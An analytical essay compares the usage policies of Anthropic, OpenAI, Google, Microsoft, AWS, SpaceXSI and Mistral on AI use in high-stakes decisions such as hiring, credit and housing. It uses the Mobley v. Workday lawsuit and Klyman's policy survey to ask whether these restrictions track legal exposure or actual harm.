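# Whether AI Usage Restrictions in High-Stakes Decisions Follow Legal Exposure or Actual Harm

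## Usage policies, automated decisions and the two things they might follow

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, publish usage policies that prohibit customers from using the models for some purposes and set conditions on others. Some of these rules cover high-stakes decisions, meaning those that materially change a person's livelihood, home, health, money, liberty or legal status. For example, a business may use Claude or GPT to help sort job applications, set a credit limit or choose a tenant, but both companies require a person to review the output before it takes effect.

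Usage policies may cover certain domains because automated decisions there have hurt people, or because somebody can sue over those decisions. The two explanations overlap, because people mostly sue over things that hurt them, but they can also lead to quite different lists of domains.

A lawsuit over hiring software shows who is involved in an automated decision. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening algorithms discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree, and he has anxiety and depression. He says he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 without getting one. He applied for one of them, a customer service job at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. These details come from his complaint, as Judge Rita Lin summarized it in a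 July 2024 order, reprinted in FindLaw's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's facts as true, so nobody had tested them.

No court has ruled on them since. Lin let part of the case go ahead, and in May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse a wider class action. The company described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

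Mobley is the affected person, the individual a decision is about. Unum is the deployer, the organization that uses a system to decide about people. The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model and sets its usage policy. Mobley's case has no provider, because Workday sells a finished hiring product and he has not sued the maker of any general-purpose model. But a vendor could build the same product on Claude or GPT. The vendor would then be the provider's customer, and the employers would be the vendor's customers.

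### What a usage policy is

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood that April and counted 127 distinct restrictions. "Acceptable use policy" is another name for a usage policy. These policies are binding because developers put them in a contract, either their terms of service or the license that comes with a model.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the usage policy by reference, and a business accepts those terms by consenting online or by starting to use the service. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes that the business or one of its users is breaking the policy. Such terms bind a customer only if there is a real agreement. In a suit over SuperGrok subscriptions, Bot Mutiny reports, a federal judge refused to send the dispute to arbitration under xAI's terms of service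 because the sign-up page did not display notice of them conspicuously enough.

The contract also requires a customer to defend Anthropic and cover any judgment if an outsider sues Anthropic over the customer's use of a model in violation of the usage policy. Anthropic makes a similar promise to customers only for intellectual property claims, so an employer sued for discrimination is not covered. The customer's duty does not apply to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own violation of law. This exception could matter a good deal, because it means the clause protects Anthropic best when only the customer is at fault.

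A usage policy is a contract between the provider and its customer, not a law. Employment discrimination law applies to employers whether or not they have agreed to it, and a rejected applicant can sue under it. If a product built on Claude had screened Mobley, he would not have been a party to the provider's contract, and people outside a contract usually cannot sue to enforce it. The penalties in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* range from a warning to termination of the account. The main penalty in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, is also loss of access. These penalties do not compensate the applicant, and both companies tell customers that their rules do not replace legal requirements. Klyman adds that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so outsiders can seldom find out whether a restriction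 has been enforced.

A usage policy is also different from a refusal. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they run filters that block certain outputs. Klyman classes these under "model behavior policies", which govern the model, whereas a usage policy governs the user. The two largely coincide for things like malware, but they hardly can for high-stakes decisions. A model can rank 200 résumés without any sign of trouble, but whether the employer has complied depends on whether a qualified person with the power to change the ranking reviewed it before the rejections went out, which the model cannot observe. An employer can therefore get an answer from the model and still violate the policy. Anthropic also tells users that running into a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy.

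### Legal exposure

Legal exposure is the loss that a named party can expect from lawsuits and enforcement over a use. As a formula:

*exposure = chance of a claim × (chance of losing × cost of losing + cost of defence)*

The cost of defence is separate from the chance of losing because a party pays it even when it wins. Workday has been paying to defend itself in court since 2023, though no court has found it liable.

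The chance of a claim can be small even when everything else in the formula is large. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), yet few people have sued over it. Experts say this may be because many applicants do not know that software screened them, and because suits over new technology are complicated. If the first reason is right, a provider that requires deployers to tell applicants about the AI, as Anthropic does, is probably increasing those deployers' legal exposure.

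The phrase "the legal exposure in hiring" is unclear unless it specifies who is exposed. Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and drops everyone over forty. The employer is legally exposed but the spreadsheet's maker is not, because the spreadsheet does not make the hiring decision.

Lin also gave Workday's counsel a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Counsel accepted that an intentional discrimination claim against those employers would fail, so it seems that nobody is liable unless the vendor can be. Lin ruled that a vendor can count as the employer's agent when the employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates. That ruling raised the vendor's exposure from roughly nothing to something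 substantial, although the applicants in the hypothetical lose the same jobs either way. She did not have to consider a provider whose model underlies the vendor's product.

In hiring, lending and housing, much of the legal exposure comes from two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination on a protected ground such as race or sex. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant meant to discriminate, not just that it knew a practice would hurt a group. Disparate impact is liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately burdens a protected group without adequate justification. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent, but does have to trace the disparity to a specific practice.

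In July 2024 Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended the outcome. His disparate impact claims were the only part of his federal case that survived the ruling.

### Harm

Harm is the loss that affected people suffer from decisions, compared with what would have happened without the system:

*harm = people decided about × rate of wrong or unjustified outcomes × severity, less the harm that human decision-makers would have caused*

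A rejection is wrong if the applicant was qualified, and unjustified if the reason for it has nothing to do with the job. The final subtraction matters because recruiters also reject qualified applicants, and some recruiters are prejudiced. A tool could turn away thousands of qualified applicants and still do less harm than the recruiters it replaced, which would make the figure negative.

Workday has made an argument of this kind. According to Bot Mutiny, it told the court that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is the right sort of comparison, but people who have joined a lawsuit about rejections are a poor sample, since nearly all of them will report rejections whatever the software did. A proper version would need rejection rates for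 similar applicants with and without the tool, and the filings do not even include a count of the applicants whom the software rejected. Workday also says the discovery data does not include ages. After nearly four years, the best-known case on AI hiring has produced a good deal of information about legal exposure but almost none about the amount of harm.

Severity is also hard to measure. One rejection does little harm if the next employer assesses the applicant afresh. But if a hundred employers use the same screening software, they may all reject the same applicant, and a single flaw in the software could keep someone out of work for years. This is roughly what Mobley alleges.

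A total can also hide who bears the loss, so any serious estimate of harm has to look at groups as well as the sum. A hiring tool might make fewer mistakes than recruiters do overall but concentrate them on older applicants. Its harm would be negative by the formula, but its deployer may still face a disparate impact claim. Another tool might reject qualified people more or less at random. It would harm many of them, but they would have no claim under discrimination law because no protected group does worse than any other.

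### What it would mean to follow exposure or harm

If the restrictions follow legal exposure, the lists of restricted domains should include those with the most exposure and leave out those with little. The lists should also change when exposure changes. The same two tests apply to harm.

Some invented numbers show how far the rankings can differ. Suppose a state agency uses a model to decide applications for emergency aid, and a large company uses one to screen applicants for management jobs.

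| | Emergency aid | Management hiring |
|---|---|---|
| People decided about | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outcomes with the model | 5% | 10.5% |
| Wrong outcomes with human decision-makers | 3% | 10% |
| Loss per wrong outcome | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm | $4,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a claim against the deployer | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of losing | 20% | 40% |
| Cost of losing | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
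| Cost of defence | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Deployer's legal exposure | $20,000 | $900,000 |

Emergency aid produces forty times the harm of hiring but only one forty-fifth of the legal exposure. A provider that could restrict only one of them would choose emergency aid if it followed harm and hiring if it followed exposure. However, these exposure figures are for deployers. A provider worried about its own exposure would have to re-estimate the lower half of the table, and the order might differ.

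To test this over time, suppose a change in the law cuts the chance of a claim in hiring from 30% to 3%. The company's exposure drops to $90,000 while the harm stays at $100,000. A provider that followed exposure would then have a reason to loosen its rule on hiring, while one that followed harm would leave the rule alone. The US federal government's retreat from disparate impact in 2025 and 2026 is a real example of roughly this kind of change. An improvement in the model would provide the opposite test. If its error rate in hiring fell to the recruiters' 10%, the harm would disappear, but the exposure might barely change if the remaining errors still fell on one group.

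The lists change often enough to make this worth checking. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021. In 2025, Anthropic said its extra requirements for legal, financial and employment uses applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. In its current policy, they apply to anyone who uses its products to make a recommendation in those areas.

Both tests are less reliable than the table suggests. Harm and legal exposure are probably both high in many domains, and a list that includes those domains fits either explanation, so the informative cases are those where the two differ. A match also doesn't reveal a provider's motive, because legislators tend to regulate where people have already been hurt. A provider that merely copied its list from a statute would therefore appear to be following harm. Timing is hard to interpret because companies revise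 policies for many reasons. OpenAI's October 2026 update, for example, clarified its requirements for high-stakes uses, but it also dealt with children, national security and the training of rival models. A revision is decent evidence only if it affects the domain in question and comes after the change that supposedly caused it.

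## What the policies restrict

The largest American providers broadly agree that customers may use their models to help make hiring, lending and housing decisions, as long as a person is involved. They disagree about how much that person must do and which other decisions the rule should cover.

OpenAI prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It uses the words "such as" to introduce twelve areas as examples: employment, housing, education, credit and other finance, insurance, medicine, law, migration, essential government services, critical infrastructure, the safety components of products, and a combined entry for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The restriction applies when a step materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". OpenAI does not define human review,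 so customers have to decide who should do it and how thorough it must be.

Anthropic's policy is much more specific and sets conditions for AI recommendations in eleven areas: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. A qualified person must review the recommendation, and the affected person must be able to learn that AI was involved. Anthropic bans using AI for criminal justice decisions. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record from a service that archives companies' terms, gives November 12, 2026, as the effective date.

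Two of OpenAI's areas, critical infrastructure and product safety components, mostly concern machinery. Anthropic has separate rules for hardware that can hurt people, which require that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower. It requires human supervision of an automated decision in a high-risk domain if the decision has a "material detrimental impact" on someone's rights. Its examples of these domains are employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare. The rule doesn't cover decisions that help the person, so a bank could apparently let Google's models approve loans without supervision as long as someone supervised the refusals.

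The April 2025 version of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* lists effects rather than domains. It requires "appropriate human oversight" for applications that may have a consequential impact on someone's legal or financial position, life or employment opportunities, or human rights, or that may cause physical or psychological harm. Microsoft was still applying the code through its product terms in 2026.

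The *Responsible AI Policy* (2025) of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers who make "consequential decisions" to evaluate the risks and put in place appropriate human oversight, testing and other safeguards, but it does not ban unreviewed decisions outright. Customers also agree to tell AWS about their intended uses if it asks. The policy covers other companies' models as well as Amazon's own, and Anthropic's policy applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, so an employer that screens applicants with Claude on AWS has to comply with both.

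The strictest wording is in the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models. The policy prohibits "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect someone's well-being, safety, or legal or material rights, such as credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, legal and medical decisions. It states no exception for human review, but the rule may be weaker than it looks because a decision that a person reviews may no longer count as automated. SpaceXSI also put the clause under the heading "Not complying with laws or regulations", so a customer could argue that it only covers decisions that are already illegal.

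Suppose a landlord gets 500 rental applications a month. A model scores them and sends out the rejections, and every Friday an employee checks 20 of them. This violates Anthropic's policy, which requires review before a decision takes effect. SpaceXSI's wording prohibits it too. Google might accept the Friday check as supervision. Under OpenAI's rule, the answer depends on whether checking a sample counts as human review, and under Microsoft's and AWS's rules it depends on what is "appropriate" for rental applications. If the employee read every application before the rejections went out, the landlord would probably comply with the other five policies, and with Anthropic's too if the employee was qualified and the landlord told applicants about the AI.

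### Which domains each company names

In the table below, "human review" means that a company allows the use with some form of human review, supervision or oversight. Microsoft is missing because it does not name domains.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | AWS | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Human review | Human review | Human review | Human review | Banned if automated |
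| Credit | Human review | Human review | Human review | Human review | Banned if automated |
| Housing | Human review | Human review | Human review | Human review | Banned if automated |
| Medical care | Human review | Human review, except some approvals | Human review | Human review | Banned if automated |
| Legal matters | Human review | Human review | Human review | Human review | Banned if automated |
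| Insurance | Human review | Human review, except some approvals | Human review | Not mentioned | Banned if automated |
| Education | Human review | Human review | Not mentioned | Human review | Banned if automated |
| Public benefits | Human review | Human review, except full approvals | Human review | Human review | Not mentioned |
| Immigration | Human review | Human review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
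| Criminal justice | Banned without OpenAI's approval | Banned | Not mentioned | Human review in court proceedings | Not mentioned |

All five companies list employment, credit or finance, housing, medical care and legal matters. Some lists omit other areas, but these gaps probably matter less than they seem to, because most of the lists are open-ended. SpaceXSI's examples, for instance, end with "other important decisions", which could easily include a decision to stop someone's benefits.

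Unlike the others, Anthropic's list is closed, and each area has its own definition, so a decision outside the eleven areas does not require review. For example, an online marketplace that uses Claude to decide which sellers to suspend may take away some sellers' livelihoods, but it isn't clear that sellers count as workers, and none of the other areas fits. OpenAI's broader wording could cover the same decision.

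The companies differ most over criminal justice. Anthropic's customers may not use Claude to "make or suggest" decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute or sentence someone, or to grant or revoke early release. Because the ban includes suggestions, it applies even if a human reviews Claude's output. Police and courts may still use Claude for legal research. AWS lists judicial proceedings among the consequential decisions that customers may use AI to make with proper oversight. A judge could therefore use one of Amazon's own models to help with a sentence without breaking AWS's policy, but could not use Claude on AWS to do so.

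OpenAI and Microsoft both ban using profiling or personal traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Microsoft exempts tools that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on verifiable facts.

Anthropic treats asylum and parole differently, which is slightly odd because both decisions can determine whether a person is free. Claude may recommend refusing someone asylum if a qualified official reviews the recommendation, because immigration status is one of the eleven areas, but it may not recommend releasing a prisoner on parole, whoever reviews it.

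According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026), the French provider Mistral prohibits using its products for investment, legal or medical advice without "proper qualification", a phrase it does not define. In late 2025 Mistral also prohibited content related to managing or operating critical infrastructure in energy, transportation and water. ConductAtlas dates the current version of the policy to June 11, 2026.

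### Anthropic's conditions in detail

Anthropic defines the eleven areas by what the model does. Employment includes screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates, setting shifts or pay, and evaluating a worker's performance. Housing includes ranking applications and starting an eviction. Credit includes producing a score that a lender uses to decide. A ranking therefore counts as a recommendation even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

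The first condition is a qualified reviewer, someone whose training or experience in the field equips them to judge the output and who has any license the law requires for the underlying activity. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and must "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. They remain responsible for the result. Anthropic does not specify how long a review should take or how many recommendations one person may handle. A recruiter with ten years' experience is presumably qualified, but the employer initially decides whether the recruiter could meaningfully review 300 rankings in an afternoon.

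The second condition, disclosure, requires customers to clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or is the subject of the decision, that AI helped to produce it. They do not have to name Anthropic or Claude, or explain what the model recommended or why, so a rejected tenant might learn that a model was involved without learning that it had misread a bank statement.

There is an exemption from review for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person. Where the law permits, a customer may act on Claude's recommendation without a reviewer in four situations:

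- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage, or giving prior authorization, for treatment that a clinician ordered
- finding someone eligible for a healthcare service or program
- awarding someone a public benefit or service, or continuing it

A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify for the exemption. If a benefits office receives 1,000 applications and Claude recommends full approval for 700 of them, staff have to review only the other 300. The exemption removes only the review condition, so the office apparently still has to tell all 1,000 applicants about the AI.

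Nothing similar exists for hiring, housing or credit. A bank needs a reviewer even when Claude recommends giving an applicant the full loan at the best rate. Reviewing favorable decisions makes sense in hiring and housing, where accepting one applicant often means rejecting another, but this reason applies less to credit. Google's "detrimental" test appears to exempt favorable decisions in all these domains, so a lender would need more reviewers under Anthropic's policy than under Google's.

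Anthropic also excludes cases in which the model applies "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" and exercises no judgment about the individual. If an employer tells Claude to reject every applicant without a driver's license, nobody has to review those rejections, even though rejecting candidates is on the employment list. Someone does have to review them if the employer tells Claude to reject everyone without relevant experience, because Claude must judge what is relevant.

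This exclusion makes sense if the worry is that the model will judge badly, but it also lets employers apply bad rules without review. If the job involves no driving, the employer would turn away good applicants quickly and consistently, with no reviewer to notice. Judge Lin's hypothetical spreadsheet, which drops every worker over forty, also applies a fixed rule. An employer who had Claude apply that rule would not need a reviewer under this part of the policy, but would violate Anthropic's separate ban on illegal uses.

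Another exclusion covers internal research, drafting and summarization that is not the final recommendation. If Claude writes a two-line summary of each résumé and a recruiter chooses from the summaries, the employer can argue that Claude made no recommendation. But a summary that omits a candidate's best job could keep them from getting an interview, just as a low ranking would. This exclusion is probably the most useful one for employers who want to avoid the conditions.

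### Exceptions for governments and approved partners

Both Anthropic and OpenAI can waive parts of their policies. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to the public mission and legal authority of "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately limit the potential harms. The general policy does not exclude any domain from such contracts, so an agency could in principle negotiate an exception to the criminal justice ban.

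OpenAI can make exceptions for any partner, public or private. It decides case by case, based on the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Each exception applies only to the approved partner and use. Customers need OpenAI's approval before they use its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. Even for approved customers in those fields, OpenAI's *Principles for national security partnerships* rules out support for high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", including decisions to use force. It also rules out mass domestic surveillance and uses that evade legal oversight.

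Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. The public-benefit exception is broad enough to cover almost any government program that Google thinks worthwhile.

These exceptions matter more in the table's rows on public benefits, immigration and criminal justice, where governments decide nearly all cases, than in those on hiring and lending, where private companies make most decisions. For government decisions, the published policy may not be the one that applies to the agency. Similarly, Klyman noted in 2024 that it was unclear how far custom contracts between developers and the firms that distribute their models altered the published restrictions.

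### How the wording changed

Anthropic at first restricted decisions more tightly than advice, and its restrictions on decisions looked like bans. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from "making automated decisions" about people's employability or their eligibility for housing or financial products. It also prohibited decisions about parole and sentencing. Businesses could use Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice if a qualified professional reviewed the content and the business disclosed the use of AI.

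In June 2024 Anthropic moved hiring, housing and credit onto a list of "High-Risk Use Cases", which it allowed with human review and disclosure. It kept the earlier wording on employability, employment determinations and housing almost unchanged, and added résumé screening and hiring tools. The list also included insurance, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published journalism. Parole and sentencing stayed on the prohibited list.

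Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which announced these changes, described them as "adding requirements" and did not mention that any ban had ended. The 2023 policy prohibited "automated" decisions, and its text supports two readings. If it banned all use of Claude in hiring decisions, the announcement was misleading. But an employer could have argued that a decision with a human reviewer was not automated. On that reading, unreviewed rejections were off-limits both before and after June 2024, and the main change was that Anthropic spelled out what employers had to do.

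The 2024 review requirement covered content or decisions provided to consumers or the public, and also "decisions made about an individual". In August 2025, Anthropic limited the requirement to consumer-facing outputs, calling the change a clarification. It was then no longer obvious that the most common kind of hiring tool needed a reviewer, because résumé rankings go to recruiters, and a vendor that sells them to employers deals only with businesses.

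The 2026 policy mostly settles this, because it no longer contains that limit. Several other details changed between the 2024 and 2026 versions:

- In 2024 the reviewer had to be a "qualified professional" in the field. Now relevant training or experience is enough unless the law requires a license, but the reviewer must have authority to change the recommendation.
- In 2024 a business had to disclose its use of AI to "customers or end users". A job applicant is arguably neither. The current policy explicitly covers the person who is the subject of the decision.
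- Public benefits and immigration status are now on the list. Journalism is not.
- The criminal justice ban, which used to give only parole and sentencing as examples, now also names decisions to investigate, charge, arrest and prosecute.

The 2026 version is stricter than the 2024 version about who must be told, but looser about credentials. It also exempts favorable decisions, which the 2024 version did not. Its exclusion for fixed rules has a partial precedent in the 2024 version, whose review requirement applied to "subjective decisions".

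According to the changelog in OpenAI's policy, the company originally required developers to submit their applications for review, and until October 2022 they had to wait for approval. In November 2022 it dropped registration and relied on monitoring instead. OpenAI now requires prior approval again for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

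In October 2025 OpenAI prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" without review. The 2026 version replaces "decisions" with "actions", which it defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps. The change matters most for AI agents, which can operate websites and software for a user. An agent that files an immigration form or moves someone's savings has not clearly made a decision about anyone, but it has made a submission or transaction that could harm the user. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* has a similar rule for its ChatGPT agent, which users may not set to trade stocks automatically. Microsoft had already revised its code in April 2025 to address autonomous systems, and its human oversight clause covers both decisions and actions.

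OpenAI also narrowed its rule on professional advice. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 changes, quotes a ban on the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. The 2026 rule applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, so it more clearly excludes someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease.

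SpaceXSI made the largest change. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect that January, had no clause on high-stakes decisions. Its closest rule prohibited operating in a regulated industry without following that industry's regulations. By August 2026 the company had the broad prohibition described above. Google last revised its policy on December 17, 2024, and AWS last revised its policy on January 13, 2025.

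### Klyman's survey of 30 policies

Klyman's 2024 study shows what the wider industry restricted before most of these revisions. Klyman took a list of developers from earlier research and looked for binding restrictions in each company's terms of service, then in the license for its main model, and then in any documents these incorporated. Klyman read the policies line by line to compile the list of 127 prohibited uses, then read them again to record which ones each policy prohibited.

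The most common restrictions had little to do with high-stakes decisions. Twenty-six of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and 26 prohibited harassment or abuse. Bans on privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only eight policies restricted medical advice. Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI also restricted legal and financial advice. But all 30 policies banned illegal content, so even one that didn't mention hiring would have prohibited generating unlawful content for use in hiring.

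Meta was one of the stricter developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its Llama 2 license covered 44 of the 127 categories. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, was not among the five companies that restricted legal and financial advice, but its terms prohibited content that subverts state power or damages "the honor and interests of the state", wording that Klyman traces to Chinese government safety requirements.

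Klyman also measured how similar the policies were:

*similarity = number of categories marked the same way in both policies ÷ 127*

Two policies count as matching on a category when both prohibit it or neither does, so short policies look alike. The Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, prohibited six categories, and the American company Together prohibited seven. Even if they had no prohibitions in common, they would differ on only 13 categories and have a similarity of 0.90. Anthropic prohibited 69, the most of any developer, so its similarity to the Technology Innovation Institute could not have exceeded about 0.50.

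Length explains only part of the difference between policies. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against Meta's, although policies of those lengths could have scored as high as 0.80. A score that low means that at least 13 of Meta's 44 prohibitions were missing from Anthropic's policy. Some of that difference may be in phrasing, because Klyman marked a category as present only when a policy used nearly identical language.

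## Three explanations of the restrictions

Providers say they restrict the use of AI in high-stakes decisions to protect people from harm. Some researchers and lawyers think the restrictions mainly move legal responsibility onto customers. A third possibility is that each provider took most of its list of restricted domains from existing laws and policies, then adjusted it to suit its reputation and customers, without anyone ranking the domains by harm or legal exposure.

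### Preventing harm

Anthropic says its usage policy aims to stop people from using its products to "create or contribute to real-world harm", and that its conditions for high-stakes uses are "meant to protect individuals". It gave similar reasons earlier. In 2024 it wrote that some decisions have "significant consequences for individuals" and need expertise, and in 2025 it referred to "public welfare and social equity implications".

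OpenAI's slightly different reason is that people should be able to make decisions about their own lives, and that nobody should use its services to cut them off from education or critical services. It puts its rule on high-stakes actions under the heading "Empower people", next to bans on fraud and election interference.

Anthropic's more general account of harm, *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025), distinguishes physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, and effects on individual autonomy. For each kind, staff consider likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, "technology contribution" and whether mitigation is feasible. The list does not include legal liability, and most of it fits the formula for harm given earlier. Scale is roughly the number of people subject to the decisions, and technology contribution seems close to asking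 what would have happened without the system.

But the framework is fairly weak evidence about how Anthropic chose its domains. The company published it in April 2025, but the policy that first restricted decisions on jobs, housing and credit took effect in September 2023, according to the version history in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The framework's two worked examples are about Claude operating a computer and how often Claude refuses requests. It gives no scores for particular domains, so outsiders cannot check whether evictions were rated more harmful than, say, suspensions from an online marketplace.

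Anthropic has also measured something close to harm in these domains. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, which is now long out of date, on 70 decisions about people. The researchers had a language model write 96 question templates and discarded 26 as unsuitable. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a firm should offer an accountant a job, and "yes" was always the better answer for the person. The researchers varied only the person's age, gender and race, using nine ages, three genders and five racial groups. This gave 135 versions of each question, or 9,450 in total.

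For each question they recorded the probability *p* that the model would answer yes, and converted it to log odds:

*log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))*

A group's discrimination score is roughly the average difference between its log odds of getting a yes from the model and those of a 60-year-old white man. If the model's answer was yes half the time for that man, a score of +1 would mean it was yes about 73% of the time for the other group, and −1 would mean about 27%.

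Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored people over 60. Race had a much smaller effect when the researchers signaled it through names instead of stating it. Changes to the prompt, such as telling the model that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

The study shows that Anthropic was looking for discrimination in these decisions early on. Tamkin and colleagues also wrote that they did not "endorse or permit" automated decisions in the high-risk cases. But the restrictions preceded the study by about three months, so it cannot have prompted them. The same biases appeared across most of the questions, which ranged from mortgages and parole to backstage passes and figure skating. Parole differs from figure skating in how much the person can lose, which the study did not measure. It also did not measure whether the answers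 were right, so a model that rejected every qualified applicant equally would score zero for discrimination. Plaintiffs sue over differences by race, sex and age, so a company worried about lawsuits would have wanted the same study.

Some individual clauses are better evidence for the harm view. Anthropic added public benefits to its list at some point after 2024. A provider worried about lawsuits would have little reason to do this, because government agencies are often harder to sue for damages than private companies, and people who depend on benefits can seldom pay a lawyer. But wrongly stopping a benefit can still leave someone unable to buy food.

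Anthropic's exemption for favorable decisions is less clear-cut. People rarely sue over an approval, so a provider worried about lawsuits would also exempt approvals. But it would probably exempt them in lending too, and Anthropic doesn't. Concern about harm may explain the difference. An insurance payout nearly always leaves the person better off, whereas a borrower has to repay a loan and may lose a home if they can't. The exemption doesn't follow harm perfectly, since an agency can overpay a benefit and later demand the money back.

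A skeptic could answer that almost any list can be defended as harm prevention after the fact, and that Anthropic's rules have not always followed harm. From September 2025, its review requirement covered only consumer-facing outputs. Harm hardly seems to justify that limit, since an applicant loses the same job whether the software sends the rejection or gives a recruiter a ranking. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new version draws on misuse the company observed in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, but it presents the changes to the high-risk requirements in areas like health and finance as clarifications.

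Anthropic dropped the consumer-facing limit in 2026, which helps its case. It also has a reasonable excuse for citing so little evidence on decisions. Anthropic says it updates the policy based on how people use its models. This kind of monitoring is much better at finding a network of fake news sites than an unfair eviction, because usage data can include a rental application but not what happens to the family afterwards.

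If the harm view is right, the strictest conditions should apply where models do the most damage compared with human decision-makers, even if the victims cannot sue. Providers should relax a rule when their models improve or when research shows that reviewers do not catch the models' errors, but not merely because a government has stopped enforcing a law.

### Shifting responsibility to customers

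Klyman calls usage policies "a means of shifting responsibility (and liability)" for risky uses from developers and distributors to users. Klyman argues that social media companies' content rules similarly shift blame for toxic posts from the platforms whose algorithms spread them to the people who write them. In Klyman's view, developers choose what to prohibit largely because of "the need to reduce their own legal, political, and reputational risks". Only the first of these risks is legal exposure, so the argument also partly supports the third explanation.

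Klyman also says that policies often give users duties they are poorly placed to carry out. The user in a high-stakes decision is typically a business. A large bank can probably test a model before relying on it, but a landlord with six apartments realistically can't, and both are responsible for the result under the same policy.

Indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's legal losses, are the most direct evidence for this view. Meta's Llama licenses, quoted by Klyman, make users indemnify Meta against "any claim by any third party" arising from their use of the model, even if they followed the usage policy. Anthropic's business terms are narrower, because the customer pays only if its use violated the policy. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor makes users cover claims that arise from unauthorized use, from breaking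 the law or from content they submit. GitHub's Copilot terms make users fully responsible for the tool's suggestions.

Consumer terms are similar. A landlord who pastes rental applications into a personal Claude account accepts Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include the usage policy. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 2025, with two annotators answering 59 questions about each service. None of the six promised accurate outputs, and all made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, although users cannot control how the model works. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) also finds that AI companies are using their terms to shift accountability onto users.

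All this shows that providers want to limit their liability, but it doesn't explain why they single out housing or hiring. Indemnities also appear in the terms of tools built for other purposes, such as coding. Every policy in Klyman's survey already banned illegal content, so a provider could try to rely on a general rule of that kind when a customer discriminates unlawfully.

The specific rule may still make an indemnity easier to enforce. Suppose a hiring tool built on Claude rejects an applicant, the applicant sues Anthropic, and Anthropic wants the employer to pay. If Anthropic relied on its ban on illegal uses, it would have to argue that the rejection was unlawful, which is what the applicant is trying to prove. Under the human-review rule, Anthropic would only have to show that nobody reviewed the rejection. Such a rule is most useful where people are likely to sue.

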